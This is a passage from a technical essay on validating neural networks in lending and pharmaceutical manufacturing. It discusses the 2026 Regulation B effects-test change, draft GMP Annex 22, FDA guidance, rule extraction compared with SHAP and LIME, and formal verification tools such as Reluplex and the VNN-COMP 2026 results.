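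A stand-in is harder to detect. For example, 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group might live in district 7, but only 100 of 1,000 from another. The rule "if the applicant lives in district 7, reject; otherwise accept" would then accept 40 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second, even though it never mentions ethnicity. The rule for sector C in Bene1 could work the same way if most people in that sector were women. Nobody can tell from the rule whether they were, because it contains no information about who works there.

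The legality of such a rule in the United States depends on the statute, and Regulation B changed in 2026. Since 1977, the regulation had referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. The CFPB's April final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed that reference on the grounds that the statute has no wording about effects and the old text relied solely on legislative history. Section 1002.6(a) now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in determining whether there is discrimination.

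Under the new official comment, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and somebody designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. Openly treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains illegal even without conscious intent.

The change took effect on July 21, 2026 and is in dispute. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that it contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Fair-housing groups and two analytics companies sued in May. They argue that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" already covers effects, as the Supreme Court held for similar wording in employment law, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*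 (2026). They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and lenders are subject to the new text unless a court sets it aside (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). Written arguments in that case run until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a separate suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed on October 29.

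Other laws still restrict practices with discriminatory effects. The CFPB's final rule acknowledges that the Supreme Court accepted claims based on such effects in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. *Discrimination by Effect*, a housing finance regulation in the California Code of Regulations, requires a lender to show that a practice with a clear discriminatory effect is necessary for a legitimate business purpose. The district rule could therefore be lawful for a car loan under the current Regulation B but open to challenge for a mortgage.

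Extracted rules help with these tests to different degrees. Measuring an effect is a statistical question, because the inspector needs to know which groups real applicants belong to. The rules can then show which condition causes the difference, and the lender can calculate what would happen without that condition. But lenders are generally not allowed to ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, apart from exceptions such as self-testing and the monitoring of home loans, so the data for the calculation often won't exist.

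Extracted rules do little to establish intention. A network trained on past loans may come to rely on district 7 without anyone planning it, and the rule would be the same if someone had chosen the district to exclude an ethnic group. The evidence that distinguishes the two cases is in design documents and emails. Extraction might still affect the legal position, because a lender that reads the rule, recognises that the district stands in for ethnicity and keeps using it can no longer claim not to have known. Courts would have to decide whether that amounts to applying the criterion with discriminatory intention.

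Extracted rules seem more naturally suited to meeting the duty to give reasons for a refusal, which is close to what Baesens and colleagues had in mind. Even there, a rule may not provide what the law requires. Suppose a US lender used the Bene1 rules and refused the applicant with the €800 income. The rule that applies has five conditions, covering the purpose of the loan, income, property, savings and years as a client. Changing any one of them would have led to acceptance, so the rule doesn't identify a principal reason, and one of the possible reasons is that the applicant's income is too high.

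## Pharmaceuticals: what regulators ask of a trained model

A drug manufacturer that uses a neural network to control a dryer has to convince an inspector that the dryer reliably produces good granules, but it does not have to explain each change in heater power. European rules currently offer little guidance on how to demonstrate this reliability with a trained network. European Pharmaceutical Review calls the area a regulatory grey zone, loosely governed by Annex 11 of the GMP guide, which covers computerised systems in general and last changed substantially in 2011.

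A planned Annex 22, on artificial intelligence, would fill the gap. The inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, and the public could comment from July to October 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). The draft relies on testing and monitoring the model and does not call for rules that people can read.

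### The case for testing the model itself

Factories already rely on experienced workers who sort tablets by eye and could not list every rule they follow. The factory shows these workers tablets with known defects, counts how many they find, and repeats the test from time to time. A clear account of their method would not make up for missing a third of the cracked tablets. A factory can reasonably judge a network the same way.

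A test also examines the network that will run in the factory, whereas extracted rules are a second model that may behave differently. And a test compares the network's answers with the correct ones. If a network misses hairline cracks because its training images were too coarse, a perfectly faithful rule set would miss them too, and each rule might look sensible to a reader. Testing the network on a few hundred cracked tablets would reveal the fault in an afternoon.

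Testing works just as well on networks that have no readable description. This matters in tablet inspection, where the input is a photograph and extracted formulas quickly become too large for people to read.

Testing can estimate how often a network is wrong, but it cannot show how the network behaves on every possible input. Suppose the dryer network fails only on a combination of heat and dryness that occurs once in 100,000 readings. A representative test of 10,000 readings has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such case. Regulators address this by having experts list the rare conditions so that they can be included in the test data, but this only works for conditions the experts think of.

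### Which models the draft allows

The draft PIC/S published covers models that learned from data and are used in critical applications, defined as those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that are static, meaning they do not change during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs.

The draft's exclusion covers models whose answers to the same input can vary between runs, and the draft explicitly applies it to generative AI and large language models. Manufacturers could use those for less important work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable. A network that outputs a probability is not excluded if it is deterministic, for example if it puts the chance of a defect at 0.93 every time it receives the same image.

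These limits suit rule extraction, which also works best on fixed networks. It is less clear how well the draft suits neural controllers, because it gives prediction and classification as examples of what it covers, and the performance measures it suggests are for a classifier that accepts or rejects products.

Because of the feedback loop, records from the old controller do not show how the dryer would behave under the new one. A manufacturer could compare the network's individual decisions with an expert's, but it would presumably still need to dry real batches under the validation procedure of Annex 15 to show that the whole loop works.

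### Intended use, subgroups and acceptance criteria

Under clause 3 of the draft, the manufacturer would describe in detail what the model is for and what inputs it will receive, including rare variations and possible errors. An expert in the process would be responsible for the description, which would need approval before testing. Anyone extracting rules from the model could use the same description, since it specifies the range of inputs over which the rules have to agree with the network.

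Where applicable, the manufacturer would also divide the inputs into subgroups, for example by factory, equipment, material or type of defect. Suppose a test contains 960 chipped tablets and 40 cracked ones, and the network finds 950 of the chipped and 24 of the cracked. It finds 97.4 per cent of the defective tablets but only 60 per cent of the cracked ones. Clause 4 allows different acceptance criteria for different subgroups, so the manufacturer could set a minimum for cracked tablets that this network would fail.

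Experts would normally choose subgroups from what they know about the process. Extracted rules could add subgroups based on what the network does. If a rule for the dryer changes at a granule size of 300 micrometres, and no expert had thought this size important, it would be sensible to test granules smaller and larger than that. This use of rules fits the purpose of the clause, though the draft does not mention it.

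Clause 4 also contains a "no decrease" condition, which means that the manufacturer may not set criteria that a model could pass while doing worse than the old process. The manufacturer therefore has to know how well the old process performed. If human inspectors find 92 per cent of defects, the network has to find at least 92 per cent.

A small test can't reliably establish that a network is better than the inspectors at finding defective tablets. If the network finds 95 of 100, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its detection rate is at least 89.8 per cent. If it finds 950 of 1,000, the lower limit is above 93 per cent.

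### Test data

The draft's clause 5 requires test data that represent the full range of intended use, with enough examples in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a network finds at least 99 per cent of defects, a manufacturer needs at least 299 defective tablets, even if the network misses none. If the manufacturer must meet the same standard for each of four types of defect at each of two factories, it needs 2,392. Good factories produce few defective tablets, so collecting that many could take years.

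The draft advises against generating test data or labels, for instance with generative AI, although this would be quicker, and anyone who does so must justify it fully. This is a problem for pedagogical extraction, which often relies on invented inputs. However, extracting rules requires only the network's answer to each input, which is always available, whereas testing also requires the true answer, which doesn't exist for an invented tablet. A manufacturer could therefore use invented inputs to study the network and real ones to test it, as long as it keeps the two sets of results separate.

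Labels need checking too, for example by several experts working independently or by laboratory tests. Any preparation of the data, such as rescaling, has to be specified in advance. Rescaling also makes extracted rules harder to interpret. If a network receives a temperature of 65 °C as 0.42, an inspector cannot interpret a rule about values above 0.42 until someone converts the threshold back to degrees.

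Clause 6 concerns the independence of the test data. Developers must never have had access to the data, and the system that stores it must log who opens or changes it. If a small company can't keep developers separate from the staff who have access to the test data, someone who may have seen the data can work on the model only together with a colleague who has not. A second photograph of the same tablet does not generally count as a new example.

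The manufacturer must also record how many times it has used the test data. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a network on the same 200 defective tablets, and each version's true detection rate is 95 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will typically score about 97.5 per cent by luck. The same problem arises when a team extracts rules, finds a fault, retrains the network and tests it again, so the new version needs to be tested on data that played no part in the repair.

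Clause 7 follows the same pattern as Annex 15, from the test plan to the investigation of failures. If the manufacturer leaves out any of the test data, it must also investigate and justify the omission.

### SHAP, LIME and extracted rules

Clause 8, on explainability, comes closest to requiring an explanation of how a network works. During testing, the system should record which features of the input contributed to a particular decision, such as rejecting a tablet. The draft suggests SHAP, LIME and heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most. It does not mention rule extraction, but does not exclude it, since SHAP and LIME are only examples.

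LIME explains one prediction by running the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model, often a linear one, to the outputs. The simple model's weights show how each feature affects the output near that input.

SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and a reference prediction among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature changes from its reference value to its actual one, taken over all the orders in which the features could change.

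The small ReLU network from the first section shows how these differ from rules. Its output is 1.7 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and 0.2 at a reference point where both inputs are 0. Changing x₁ first raises the output from 0.2 to 4.7. Changing x₁ after x₂ raises it from −0.3 to 1.7. The share of x₁ is the average of these two effects, 4.5 and 2, which is 3.25. The same calculation gives x₂ a share of −1.75, and the two shares add up to the difference of 1.5 between the two outputs. In practice, SHAP averages over many reference points instead of using one.

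LIME, applied to a small enough neighbourhood of the same point, would show that the output changes by 2.5 per unit of x₁ and by −3 per unit of x₂. These are the coefficients in one of the network's four exact rules. LIME therefore recovers the "then" part of the rule but not the "if" part, which specifies where the formula applies.

From these results alone, an inspector might wrongly conclude that a higher x₁ always raises the output. The complete rule set shows that moving x₁ from 0 to 0.5 lowers it when x₂ is 1. Similarly, a SHAP record may show that the air temperature reduced the heater power by 30 percentage points in one case, but not at what temperature the heater switches off. An inspector can compare a rule, but not a SHAP value, directly with a limit of 70 °C.

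SHAP and LIME have the practical advantage of coping with large networks and images, because they have to explain only one decision at a time. They also explain the decisions the network actually made. If a manufacturer used a rule set with 95 per cent fidelity to explain 2,000 test decisions, the rules would disagree with the network in 100 cases and could not explain its decisions there. Those cases might be the ones that most need an explanation.

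### The expert's review of features

Under clause 8.2, someone must review the recorded features before approving the test results, to make sure the model relies on relevant ones. A network might reject cracked tablets because the factory photographed most of them under a brighter lamp. If the test photographs have the same flaw, the network can pass the test and then fail when somebody replaces the lamp.

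Extracted rules could help here. An expert may have to look through thousands of SHAP records, where a pattern involving two features is easy to miss. In a short rule set, the condition "if the background is bright and the tablet is near the edge of the image, reject" would be easy to spot. The expert could then test the network on images of the same tablet under two lamps.

As with marital status in the lending rules, a feature's absence from the rules does not show that the network ignores it. It would be sensible to use the rules to find suspicious features, and to check the records of individual decisions for any the rules left out.

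### Confidence and monitoring

A classifier should also be able to leave difficult cases undecided. Under clause 9, the system would record the model's confidence in each prediction where applicable, and the manufacturer would set a suitable threshold. For example, a network might accept tablets with a defect probability below 0.1, reject those above 0.9 and send the rest to a person.

Rules extracted from such a system should include "undecided" as a third outcome, because rules with only "accept" and "reject" don't show which cases the network refers to a person. The proportion of examples in a decision tree's leaf that belong to one class cannot replace the network's confidence, because it describes how the tree sorted the examples rather than the network's confidence in each one.

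Once the model is in use, clause 10 requires change control. The manufacturer must document and assess any change to the model, the process or the physical objects that serve as input, and must justify a decision not to repeat the test. It must also monitor the model's performance and check whether the inputs are drifting from those in the intended use. Extracted rules may help to detect drift. If 2 per cent of readings fell under a rule during validation and 15 per cent fall under it now, something in the process has probably changed.

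The draft allows less testing of a model when a person makes the final decision. In return, the manufacturer has to monitor that person's training and consistency, as for any other manual task, and may need to have every output checked. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, gives an example of how this can go wrong in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client used an AI tool to read reports of deviations in its factories and propose a risk level for each, which the quality team then approved.

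When the company compared results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and rated deviations lower without them, although some should have been rated high risk. The reviewers had not noticed because each rating looked plausible by itself.

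A rule such as "if no word about sterility appears, the risk is never high" would have revealed the problem without months of results. But it would have been hard to extract from a tool that reads free text, and a table of ratings by site was enough to find the fault. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

### How the final annex may differ

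Annex 22 was still a draft on November 4, 2026. By November 12, PIC/S had announced changes to several other documents but not the adoption of Annex 22. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final text to the European Commission.

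Annex 22 may not apply immediately after publication. The Commission published a revised annex on product samples on June 23, 2026, and it took effect three months later. The work plan also links Annex 22 to a revision of Annex 11. Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* in April that the review of comments on Annex 22 was complete, but detailed work on some 2,900 comments about Annex 11 had not yet begun. The planned texts will cover only medicines for people, because veterinary medicines have had separate GMP rules since July 2026.

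The main dispute is whether to exclude whole types of model from critical work. Paris describes strong support among commenters for judging each use by its risk and controls instead. The industry body ISPE wants the annex to match other authorities' terms and approach to risk, and argues that differences would discourage manufacturers from adopting AI. At the February meeting, industry associations went further and asked to be allowed to use large language models in critical applications, but the regulators took no position.

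Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters were considering whether to look at a model's effect on product quality and patients instead of whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. EMA held a workshop on this question on June 30 and July 1. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* included how to validate adaptive models and whether some critical decisions are too risky to leave to a model, whatever the safeguards and human oversight.

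If the final annex allows adaptive or probabilistic models in critical work, extracted rules will suit a smaller share of the permitted models. A rule extracted from a model whose answers vary would have to give the probability of each answer, and few of the methods described so far can do that.

### The FDA's credibility framework

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance that takes a risk-based approach. It is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. The FDA describes its recommendations as non-binding. It says they draw partly on more than 800 comments on two earlier discussion papers, one of which concerned manufacturing, and on experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components since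 2016.

Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025) summarises the FDA's seven-step framework as a way to establish whether a model's output is credible for a specific context of use.

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
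5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much weight the model's output has relative to other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. For example, a network might estimate the moisture left in a batch of granules. Its influence is small if a laboratory also measures the moisture before the batch moves on, but large if the network's estimate alone decides when drying ends. In the second case, the manufacturer should expect to provide more evidence.

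A manufacturer could include extracted rules in the plan, and they would be most worthwhile for a model that strongly influences a serious decision. But the framework does not require extracted rules or rank them above other evidence. If test results can show that the model is credible, the manufacturer has no obvious reason to extract rules as well.

In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA jointly published ten guiding principles for AI, covering the whole life of a medicine from research to manufacturing and safety monitoring. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* describes them as a general framework, not binding law. The principles include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use, data documentation, performance assessment according to risk, and management of the model throughout its life. They are too general to determine whether a manufacturer should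 use SHAP, extracted rules or neither.

### The FDA's warning letter of April 2026

The FDA has warned a drug manufacturer about misusing AI, though the case did not involve a neural controller. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is the warning letter the FDA sent to the company, a small manufacturer in Michigan, on April 2, 2026. Manufacturing Chemist reports that the letter has a section on the inappropriate use of AI and is probably the first FDA enforcement action to cite such misuse as a GMP violation.

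The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* reports that the company apparently used these documents without further review, whereas the FDA expects manufacturers to check them. The company has since stopped making drugs.

AI was only one of the manufacturer's problems. AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again* also lists insects and filth in the building, missing microbiological tests of finished products, and a failure to test the identity and purity of ingredients. Extracted rules would not have helped with any of these. The letter shows that the FDA holds the manufacturer responsible for what its AI produces, but it does not show how the agency would judge a well-tested network in a dryer.

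### Comparing rules with registered limits and a design space

Extracted rules seem most useful for checking a model against the limits that a manufacturer registers when it applies for approval of a medicine. Many of these are numerical limits on settings such as temperature, and the clause-by-clause check from the previous section suits them well.

Some manufacturers also register a design space, which is a set of combinations of material properties and process settings that they have shown to give assurance of quality. The idea comes from Q8, a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together medicines regulators and the drug industry. Once a regulator has approved the design space, moving within it does not count as a change, but moving outside it does and would normally require a new regulatory procedure.

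Q8 distinguishes a design space from a collection of separately established ranges, because settings can interact. Suppose the design space for a dryer allows air temperatures from 50 to 70 °C and airflows from 100 to 200 cubic metres an hour, provided that the temperature plus a fifth of the airflow is at most 100. A network chooses both settings for each batch from the moisture of the granules, and we extract two rules from it:

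If the moisture is between 8 and 12 per cent, the temperature is 60 to 65 °C and the airflow is 150 to 170.

F: If the moisture is above 12 per cent, the temperature is 66 to 70 °C and the airflow is 160 to 180.

Under rule E, the combined value is at most 65 + 34 = 99, so every setting is allowed. Under rule F, it can reach 70 + 36 = 106. Both settings are within their own ranges, so someone who checked them separately would find nothing wrong. But the combined value can also be as low as 98, so rule F shows only that the network might leave the design space. To find out whether it does, the inspector has to query the network with the moisture of very wet batches.

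A simpler safeguard in this case is a few lines of ordinary software that calculate the combined value before each batch and block any forbidden setting. The manufacturer would be wise to install this whatever the extracted rules look like. Those rules would then mainly help engineers see when the network is likely to output a forbidden setting and correct the cause.

Even a perfect match between the extracted rules and the design space does not fulfil most GMP duties. It does not show that the moisture sensor works or that the experiments behind the design space were sound. The manufacturer still has to employ qualified people, protect the test data, verify the labels and control changes. The draft annex also requires it to hold and review the documentation for a model it buys from a supplier. If the supplier keeps the weights secret, the manufacturer can still extract rules from the model's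 outputs, but those rules do not replace records of how the supplier trained and tested the model.

### Rules for making tablets

Pharmaceutical researchers have used rules for many years, mostly to develop products. Shao, Rowe and York (2006), in *Comparison of neurofuzzy logic and neural networks in modelling experimental data of an immediate release tablet formulation*, compared an ordinary neural network with a neurofuzzy model on published data about tablets. A neurofuzzy model learns from data much as a neural network does, but its structure corresponds to fuzzy rules from the start.

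Both the neural networks and the neurofuzzy models were good at predicting the strength of the tablets and how fast the drug dissolved. The neural networks were slightly better on data that had not been used to build the models, while the neurofuzzy models also supplied rules linking causes to effects. One such rule might be "if the compression force is high and the amount of magnesium stearate is low, the tablet is strong". A tablet expert would recognise this as sensible, because magnesium stearate is a lubricant that weakens the bonds between particles.

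In a second study, *Comparison of neurofuzzy logic and decision trees in discovering knowledge from experimental data of an immediate release tablet formulation* (2007), the same team compared neurofuzzy rules with decision trees. The models predicted tablets' strength, disintegration time, crumbling, splitting and dissolution from six inputs: the amounts of four ingredients, the compression force, and how long the press held it. The two methods found similar relationships in most cases, although the team had to divide continuous results into bands for the trees.

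This agreement is encouraging because a relationship that appears in two kinds of model is less likely to be a quirk of one. Rules like these could help a manufacturer choose which settings to investigate for a design space. But the researchers learned them from experiments on tablets, not from a neural network running a process. The studies show that rules can usefully describe tablet-making, but they don't establish whether rules can show that a particular neural controller is safe.

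### Rules for predicting mutagenic impurities

Regulators already accept predictions from readable rules for one purpose, assessing traces of DNA-damaging impurities in drugs. Under the ICH guideline M7, if an impurity lacks adequate test data, the company can predict from its chemical structure whether it would cause mutations in bacteria. M7 calls for two complementary predictions, one from a system of expert rules and one from a statistical model. If neither gives cause for concern, the impurity normally needs no further mutagenicity testing.

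The expert rules mostly refer to fragments of molecules. Kazius, McGuire and Bursi (2005), in *Derivation and Validation of Toxicophores for Mutagenicity Prediction*, combined statistics with chemical knowledge to find such fragments in 4,337 compounds with known test results. Their final list of 29 fragments classified 82 per cent of these compounds correctly, and 85 per cent of another 535. They noted that different laboratories get inconsistent results from the laboratory test about 15 per cent of the time.

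Webb, Hanser and colleagues (2014) started from opaque models instead. In *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models*, they trained several kinds of statistical model on public mutagenicity data, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. The models were about 82 per cent accurate. To explain a prediction, their method breaks the molecule into fragments and queries the model on each. This shows which fragments make the model predict a mutation and which cancel the effect.

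The method does not change the model's predictions, and the fragments it identified agreed closely with known chemical mechanisms. But it explains one molecule at a time, so it is closer to LIME than to a complete rule set. The 29 fragments and the opaque models had similar accuracies, which suggests that rules may lose little accuracy in this field, although the studies used different data and cannot be compared directly.

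Submitting rules extracted from a statistical model as the second prediction under M7 would defeat the purpose of asking for two. Suppose two methods each miss 20 per cent of mutagens. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of mutagens will be missed by both. If the second method is a rule set that agrees with the first on 98 per cent of mutagens, at least 18 per cent will be missed by both. Expert systems and statistical models often rely on the same published tests, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but they are much more independent than those of a model and the rules extracted from it.

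### Acceptance by regulators

No medicines regulator is publicly known to have accepted rules extracted from a neural network as evidence that the network is valid. M7 is the nearest precedent, but the rules there are used to make a prediction about a chemical, not to validate another model. The tablet studies were research. The FDA's total of more than 500 submissions covers all kinds of AI, so it does not show whether any included extracted rules.

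This is weaker evidence against extracted rules than it may seem. The FDA publishes warning letters, but manufacturers usually keep successful validation files confidential, so an inspector could have accepted such rules without it becoming public. A manufacturer that wanted to use extracted rules would probably do best to attach them to the feature review under clause 8.2, with their fidelity for each subgroup, and to submit the ordinary test results as well. An inspector who found the rules unconvincing would then not have to reject the whole validation.

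## The case for proving requirements on the network itself

Before inspectors can check extracted rules against a requirement, they have to turn the requirement into a precise condition on inputs and outputs. Researchers who verify the network itself argue that the rules are then unnecessary. A program can check the same condition on the network's weights, so it doesn't matter how well the rules match the network.

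These researchers agree that people cannot read large networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) treat this as the reason to have a program do the checking.

A proof also covers cases that testing would almost never reach. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) cites a typical aviation requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below one in a billion per hour of flight. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

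### Two cases for every unit

The small ReLU network from the first section is enough to show how a solver works. It computes h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 2) and y = 1.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.2. Suppose y must never fall below −2.6 while both inputs are between 0 and 2. The solver assumes the opposite, that y is below −2.6 somewhere in this range, and searches for an input that fits. With each hidden unit either off or on, there are four cases:

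- If both units are off, y is 0.2.
- If only h₁ is on, y is 1.5h₁ + 0.2, which is at least 0.2.
- If only h₂ is on, y can be below −2.6 only if x₁ + 3x₂ is above 7.6. But h₁ is off only if 2x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so x₁ is at most 1.5 and x₁ + 3x₂ is at most 7.5.
- If both units are on, y is 2.5x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.3. Since h₁ is on, x₁ is at least (1 + x₂)/2, so y is at least 0.95 − 1.75x₂, which is never below −2.55.

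All four cases contradict the assumption, so the requirement holds for every input in the range. With a limit of −2.5 instead, the solver would find a counterexample at x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 2, where y is −2.55. Anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input.

Each case contains only linear inequalities, which computers handle quickly, but a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of them. It gives each unit two variables, one for the total before the activation function and one for the value after it, and at first allows pairs of values that don't satisfy the function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to settle all the others.

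### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for aircraft hardware. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

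Earlier tools for proving properties of networks had managed only 10 to 20 hidden units. The table shows what Reluplex achieved in 2017.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
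| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| For a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
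| Three other checks for consistent advice within a region | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

The two violations have different explanations. The 35 networks that sometimes rate "clear of conflict" worst are biased towards repeating their previous advice, and Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable. The requirement itself was wrong, a validation problem that no solver could have detected. The violation after "weak left" was a real discrepancy with the original table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

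### Bounds instead of cases

Later tools handle larger networks by calculating bounds on many units at once, much like the forward phase of Thrun's interval analysis. In the small network, h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 6, so y is at least −0.5 × 6 + 0.2, or −2.8. That proves a lower limit of −3 without looking at any cases, but it doesn't prove a limit of −2.6.

The bound is loose because h₂ reaches 6 only when both inputs are 2, and h₁ is then 1, not 0. Linear bound propagation tracks such connections by bounding each unit with a linear formula in the inputs instead of a single number. If the bounds are still too loose, a method called branch and bound splits one unit into its two cases and recalculates the bounds for each. It keeps splitting only where the proof still fails.

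For a limit of −2.6, splitting only on h₂ is enough, so the proof needs two cases instead of four. If h₂ is off, y is at least 0.2. If h₂ is on, it equals x₁ + 3x₂ − 2. We can leave h₁ unsplit because max(0, z) is never less than z/6, so h₁ is at least (2x₁ − x₂ − 1)/6. Substituting both into the formula for y shows that y is at least 0.95 − 1.75x₂, so it is never below −2.55.

Any fraction from 0 to 1 in place of 1/6 would have given a valid bound, but most of those bounds would have been too loose. Choosing good fractions for thousands of units is a large optimisation problem that is well suited to graphics processors.

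### The 2026 competition

An annual competition measures how well such tools work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

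The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, although some cases had originally taken days. The table shows the best result on a selection of tasks.

| Task | Inputs | Cases settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety of simple control systems | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 80 of 80 |
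| Aircraft taxiing controller compared with a linear model | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising 100 kinds of object in photographs | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image networks selected for difficulty | 3,072 or more | 38 of 60 |

The tools are strong enough for many controllers with a few sensors. Their results on photographs look worse partly because the people who proposed those tasks removed many easy cases.

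The tools also make mistakes. A tool lost 150 points for a wrong result and earned 10 for a correct one, and eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong result or a missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one penalty and Vibecheck had none, but NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. A single query to the network can confirm a reported violation but not a proof, so it would be sensible to run two independently written tools. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

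Rounding is another weak point. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer in the factory rounds every number, so the proof covers a slightly different network from the one that runs. The claim that there is no approximation between the requirement and the network is therefore slightly too strong. An engineer could allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 19.9 per cent power instead of 20.

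### Following the whole loop

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses the term open-loop verification for checking requirements on the network alone, and closed-loop verification for checking them on the whole feedback loop. Closed-loop verification also needs a model of the plant (the process under control).

Clavière and colleagues describe a closed-loop method for ACAS Xu. In their model, two aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight ahead.

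1. Start with a set of possible situations in which the intruder first comes within sensor range, 8,000 feet away.
2. Bound the networks' outputs to find every piece of advice they could give in these situations.
3. For each piece of advice, calculate a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach during the next second.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the intruder is out of range again or the region touches a circle of 500 feet around the aircraft, which counts as a collision.

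If no region touches the circle, a collision is impossible in the model. If one does, a collision may be possible, or the calculated region may be too large.

Regions can grow quickly, as the dryer example shows. Suppose, as before, that the air gains 0.1 °C between readings for each percentage point of power and loses 1 °C to its surroundings. The network sets the power to 14 per cent at 64 °C and 6 per cent at 66 °C, with a straight line in between. Air that starts between 64 and 66 °C will be between 64.4 and 65.6 °C at the next reading, so the range shrinks. But a program that treats temperature and power as independent must allow for 66 °C air with 14 per cent power, and gets a range of 63.6 to 66.4 °C. After three readings its range is 5.5 degrees wide, although the true one is only 0.4 degrees wide. Better tools track how the two quantities depend on each other, or divide the starting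 range into small pieces. These tools are improving quickly, and the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), on a competition for closed-loop tools, mentions speed-ups of up to tenfold in a year.

Proofs about the advice alone do not show whether the aircraft stay apart. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) cites a paper titled *Closed-loop ACAS Xu NNCS is unsafe* (NNCS means "neural network control system").

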